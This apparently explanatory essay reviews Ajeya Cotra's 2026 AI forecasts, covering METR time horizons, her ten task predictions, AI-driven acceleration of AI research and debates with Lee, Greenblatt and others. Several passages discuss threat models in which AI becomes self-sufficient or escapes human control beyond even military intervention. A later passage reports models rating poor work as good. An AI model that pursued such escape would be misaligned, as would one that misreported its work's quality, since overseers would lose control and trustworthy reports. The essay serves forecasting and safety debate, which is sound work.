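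If a working week is 40 hours, that is 1.7 times Cotra's January median and at the top of her range, but less than half of her March guess. Both comparisons are imprecise because most human times in the new set are estimates. If those estimates were consistently off by up to a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. The January forecast was most likely too low. The March one may have been too high, though a better model could still come out in the few weeks left in the year.

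That model may already exist. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on one exercise in speeding up the training of a small language model, along with information from Anthropic.

Models did much worse on the new open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, but the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress at designing tests. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", and it rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But there are too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

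Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the good results are weak evidence of how AI performs on ordinary work. Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the same models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Greenblatt had thought the gap between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies was only a factor of two or three.

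Naam's numbers don't contradict METR's, though, because his apply to jobs as they come up in an office and METR's apply to tidy test problems. Multiplied out, the expected 80% horizons are about nine hours and six hours. A model's 50% horizon is usually four to six times longer than that, or roughly a working week. Cotra's forecast was explicitly about METR's tasks, so Naam's argument doesn't make it wrong.

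### The ten tasks

For her other predictions, Cotra chose five areas and named two tasks in each, one she thought AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and a harder one she thought it probably wouldn't. She was about 80% sure of each prediction, so she expected to be wrong about one of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. The computation for each task could cost about as much as a person would charge to do it.

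| Area | AI probably will | Result | AI probably won't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Undecided | Win as often as a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy game | Undecided |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Undecided | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Undecided |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt | Undecided | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Undecided |
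| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel, a story game with choices | Undecided | Make an excellent original text adventure lasting ten hours or more | Undecided |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Almost certainly met | Write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theory venue could publish | Missed: AI did it |

Several of these are undecided because the rules leave so much to Cotra's judgment. She has to find the long film hard to tell apart from a festival short, and she has to consider the text adventure as good as the well-regarded *Counterfeit Monkey*. She said that if a test would be too expensive to run, she would rely on the opinions of friends who know the current models well.

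In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar problems, called the model a step change in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. This offers some indirect evidence about the two game predictions. Both require fast learning, because Cotra ruled out special training on the game and allowed only general-purpose software around the model. But solving short puzzles is different from finishing Pokémon, and very different from matching the best players of Slay the Spire 2. For logistics, video and game design, better general models make the easier tasks more likely but don't show that AI can do any of them.

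In mathematics, AI far exceeded the harder task. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, which almost certainly means that no fast method exists. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*, where he quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist on the conjecture, as saying that it introduces a completely new construction.

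On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a result any top journal would want. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of zero and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checking.

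These results also make the olympiad prediction fairly safe, because models that can settle famous research problems can very likely solve one written for high-school students to finish in an afternoon. In 2025 the best models reached gold-medal standard but all failed problem 6, usually the hardest. Cotra's prediction was about what AI could do on December 31, so a model released after the July contest counts.

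One prediction in the second group was wrong, as Cotra expected. If five independent predictions each have an 80% chance of being right, at least one will be wrong about two-thirds of the time. The size of the miss is harder to excuse, because her threshold was a single publishable paper, and within a year AI had solved problems that specialists had spent their careers on.

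## When AI might automate AI research and run without people

The small chances that Cotra gave to extreme events in 2026 rest on an argument she had made in the newsletter's first weeks.

### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine smarter than any person would design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". In *AIs accelerating AI research*, Cotra (2023) thought AI would probably take over research more gradually than people usually picture, because researchers can hand over their work a bit at a time. In the usual picture, humans do all the research until they build a superintelligence, which then does all the research and makes progress suddenly leap ahead.

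She described a loop in which researchers give language models a small part of the work, such as writing code and finding bugs, which makes the next models somewhat easier to build. The new models can do harder and more varied tasks, so the researchers hand over more work, and the following generation arrives even sooner. If nothing blocks the loop, AI systems end up doing all the work of designing AI systems and continue at a pace no human could match.

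In 2023, the evidence that AI models made researchers more productive was mostly anecdotal. Several researchers Cotra knew said the models helped them, and one had put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. Cotra wanted more systematic data. One reader replied with a survey of about 100 IT workers, who estimated that AI tools let people code twice as fast, though the reader warned against trusting the survey too much. Cotra also considered the objection that calculators and search engines had made researchers more productive without causing an explosion. She answered that the gains from AI models could be broader and could keep growing with each larger model.

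These forecasts have no calendar dates. The post's only forecast of timing is in a footnote, where Cotra guessed that AI would make humans obsolete less than a year after it fully automated AI research. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, her colleague Tom Davidson similarly guessed that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower. Neither guess can be tested until full automation happens. The claim that each generation of models speeds up research more than the last can be tested earlier, but only if someone measures the speedup.

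On this argument, forecasters who had assumed that humans would do all the research should expect milestones sooner. Cotra's example was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that models reached in 2025. This fits the argument but doesn't confirm it, since higher spending and better training methods could have produced the same result.

### Timelines from 2020 to 2026

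In her 2020 report, Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, and in a 2022 update she moved it to about 2040.

In January 2026 she also forecast when there might be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could maintain and multiply themselves indefinitely if all humans died. She thought it might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She preferred this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" because people can't loosen its definition so easily. It also matters for the risk of extinction, since an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon shut down too.

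These dates are for different events, so they don't form a single series. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra warned that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median timeline for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. Longer forecasts can shift by even more years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 under one definition of human-level AI and 2116 under another.

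Forecasts for self-sufficient AI and transformative AI can be compared, though. Self-sufficient AI has to run mines, power plants and chip factories, and a world with such machines would have changed at least as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. So anyone who thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by 2036 should think the same about transformative AI. Cotra's median for transformative AI must therefore be at least four years earlier than it was in 2022, and probably more.

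### Four long shots for 2026

| Event by the end of 2026 | What would count | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow progress by less than 25% | 10% |
| AI better than the top human expert in every field | It achieves ambitious long-term goals better than the leading expert, at comparable cost and speed | 5% |
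| Self-sufficient AI | AI and machinery could maintain and multiply themselves without people | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and even the US military couldn't stop them | 0.5% |

These are mostly steps along one path. The main way Cotra could see AI overtaking every expert in 2026 was for it to automate AI research around mid-year and then improve very fast. The main way she could see AI becoming self-sufficient was for that same AI to work out how to keep itself running with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots companies were producing, or with other machines already in use.

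Cotra thought full automation in 2026 was unlikely. If each event could only happen after the one above it, her probabilities imply that full automation would have a roughly even chance of leading to AI better than every human expert by the end of the year. That AI would have an even chance of becoming self-sufficient, and a self-sufficient AI would have a one in five chance of escaping human control.

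After Cotra published the 10% figure, several other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her it seemed a bit high. By March, after the jump in METR's time horizons, she thought it was about right again. But she thought that even predicting the automation of all software engineering required an aggressive reading of the evidence, and that AI research also needs judgment and creativity, where models were still worse than people. She thought full automation was much more likely within three or five years than in 2026.

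But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out. In November 2025, when the longest horizon was about two hours, a colleague had used the trend to argue that automation wasn't close. Less than four months later, Cotra thought such arguments had become much shakier.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that any of the four events had happened.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

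Cotra called her 25% threshold for full automation arbitrary, so in April she set out three more natural ones. They depend on how much output a sector would lose without its people ($h$) and without its machines ($a$). In farming today, $h$ is 100%, because tractors can't plan and harvest a crop by themselves. Cotra thinks $a$ is probably well over 90%, since people without machines would have to farm like medieval peasants. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

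| Threshold | Condition | Meaning when the machines are AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | $h < 100\%$ | AI makes some progress alone, however slow |
| Parity | $h < a$ | Losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | $h < 0$ | Removing the people would raise output |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A human partner is a waste of money for someone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar, because the human can do no better than accept every move the computer suggests. Full automation of AI research, with $h$ below 25%, comes somewhat after parity.

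Cotra applied the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, giving six milestones. AI production covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power plants that run them. She expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gives her medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Cotra thought reaching the production milestones would mainly require building enough robots and other machines and putting AI in charge of them.

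Cotra's median forecast of mid-2032 for parity in AI production is hard to reconcile with her forecast of a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years. At parity, machines can already produce AI without people, which is very close to self-sufficiency, so the mid-2032 date suggests self-sufficient AI in about six years. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since barely managing to produce chips without people is easier than growing indefinitely without them.

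Adequacy may also be impossible to observe. In April Cotra thought that AI agents left to do AI research alone would stop making progress within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for years might make some progress. No company would hand over its research to AI to find out. Parity is similarly hard to observe, because no company will dismiss all its researchers as an experiment. People will have to estimate it from how much AI speeds up the work and how well it does alone.

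### Greenblatt's later dates

In April Greenblatt gave medians of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for something like production parity, about one and two years later than Cotra's, respectively. His definitions are slightly different. He compares losing the people with going back to the AI of 2020, rather than with having no AI. His second milestone also requires parity in winning wars, which probably explains some of the two-year gap.

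Greenblatt himself had recently raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit under 30%, partly because models did so well on large software projects that were easy to check. He didn't raise it further because most AI research isn't like those projects. Researchers have to choose which expensive experiments to run and interpret unclear results, and he thought models' judgment was poor and improving more slowly than their other abilities. At the pace he saw, models were at least several years away from matching the judgment of the best human researchers.

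METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also pointed to the early 2030s. Most of the model's 40 sample runs reach 99% automation by the early to middle 2030s. These forecasts aren't independent evidence, since Cotra, Greenblatt and METR's researchers read and discuss one another's work.

### How fast the world would change afterwards

Cotra thinks much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about what happens after automation. Some people expect human-level AI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. To make the dispute concrete, she asked readers to suppose that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, and asked how many years of progress in batteries, materials and robotics, at the old human pace, would then happen in each calendar year.

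On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months by improving its own software, while physical technology barely changes. It then takes months, weeks or even days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this self-improvement loop only starts once robots also automate the mines, factories and power plants that AI depends on. Change is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect neither, and think AI would make research modestly faster or just stop it from slowing down.

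If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country can impose its will on the rest, but it probably can't if the weapons lead is only a year.

Cotra's dates fall between the fast and slow views, and she puts production parity a bit over two years after research parity. The gap she expects could be shorter, because the difference between two medians tends to overstate the wait. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and the later date combines those chances. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI better than every top expert are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects a wait of about 1.75 years. Cotra told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there was a "pretty good chance" of 10,000 years of progress by 2050.

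### Lee's objections about the physical world

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that machines will be able to replace people in the physical world so soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he and Cotra compared their forecasts, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median was 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

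Lee has written about robots for years and seen them take longer than expected. Six years earlier, he reported on sidewalk delivery robots at George Mason University, which worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but progress from there to 99.99% proved very hard to predict.

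Lee thinks humanoid robots are much further behind. Their hands can't match human touch and precision, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't worth buying. Even with a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, durable robots. Cotra thinks that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs much more useful, and manufacturers would already have a head start on production.

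Whether Cotra's forecast could work depends heavily on how many robots an AI population needs. She asked Lee to imagine a clear trend in which production doubled every year. Starting with 10,000 robots in the first year, that would give a total of about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13, if none broke down. Her forecast could therefore work if an AI population needs only millions of robots, the number she mentioned, but not if it needs Lee's 100 million. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives some reason to doubt the trend. Production is growing quickly, but from tiny numbers, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the robots can't do much useful work yet. Epoch AI still counts the growth as some evidence, since manufacturers haven't invested much in automated production lines.

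Lee also pointed out that a lot of industrial knowledge isn't written down. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI on this work before then, because it is profitable, and that future AI would be much better at learning by trial and error. Her answer is good for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable jobs further up the supply chain. For those jobs, she is relying on general-purpose robots that can learn almost anything.

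Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, such as fixing a machine at a mine in Chile. When Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could do this remaining work for the whole AI industry, he said it would take far more. She guessed that AI depends on tens of millions of people today, and wanted someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. Both said they would watch how many humanoid robots are made and what they can do. Neither would be surprised if AI got much smarter before robots caught up, but Cotra thinks it more likely than Lee does that a superintelligence would skip humanoid robots, for instance by designing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology.

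### Evidence from late 2026

On November 5, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researchers estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and that its researchers saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check this properly because the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative.

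Cotra argued that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better models come partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally before and computing power kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Algorithms in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple formula Cotra used, where both matter equally,

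$$\text{research speed} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computing power}}$$

so tripling the speed with the same computing power takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, she got a range of about four to nine times. She then raised her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

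The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress had sped up by only 1.3 times, the same reasoning would imply only about 1.7 to 2.6 times as much labor, before any allowance for harder discoveries. Cotra called her figure very uncertain but considered the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is not a new median forecast, but it makes her April date of early 2030 for research parity look late.

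Other forecasters did change their dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. In August, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They define the milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI, which is close to Cotra's research parity.

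Davidson (2026) examined the feedback loop stage by stage in *Updates from METR report*. Better models had added much more research labor than he expected, so he now expects full automation sooner. He was less sure that the loop would keep accelerating afterwards. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop AI from speeding up research much, but the shortage could still limit the speedup later. Some of the faster progress also came from improvements such as reinforcement learning, which made research more productive without extra labor.

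Another reason for caution is that a speedup measures only one side of parity. If AI has doubled the pace of research, taking it away would halve progress, so $a$ is about 50%. Parity then requires AI to sustain more than half the current pace without people. METR's speedup estimate doesn't show whether it could, because a company could get a lot of help from AI and still make no progress without its staff.

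The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain essential in this way. He noted that a chart of automation at Anthropic still showed the highest level at 0%. He expects AI to take over any work people understand well enough to specify as a task, while humans do the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He argued that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. METR's figures suggest that AI research at Anthropic has sped up more than that, but they don't refute his point that the hard-to-define work would remain with humans.

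Greenblatt ran into a similar limit in the spring, when he tried to automate small AI safety projects. He writes for Redwood Research that his system could do pieces of fairly straightforward projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was the models' judgment. They made poor choices or rated something as good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them work much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. Newer models still have this problem. In November, METR's researchers found that none of the tests AI had designed for them were useful.

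AI can have poor judgment and still produce the speedup METR found. Greenblatt thinks a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so AI that works like a very fast engineer with mediocre judgment could speed up progress a great deal while people supply the ideas.
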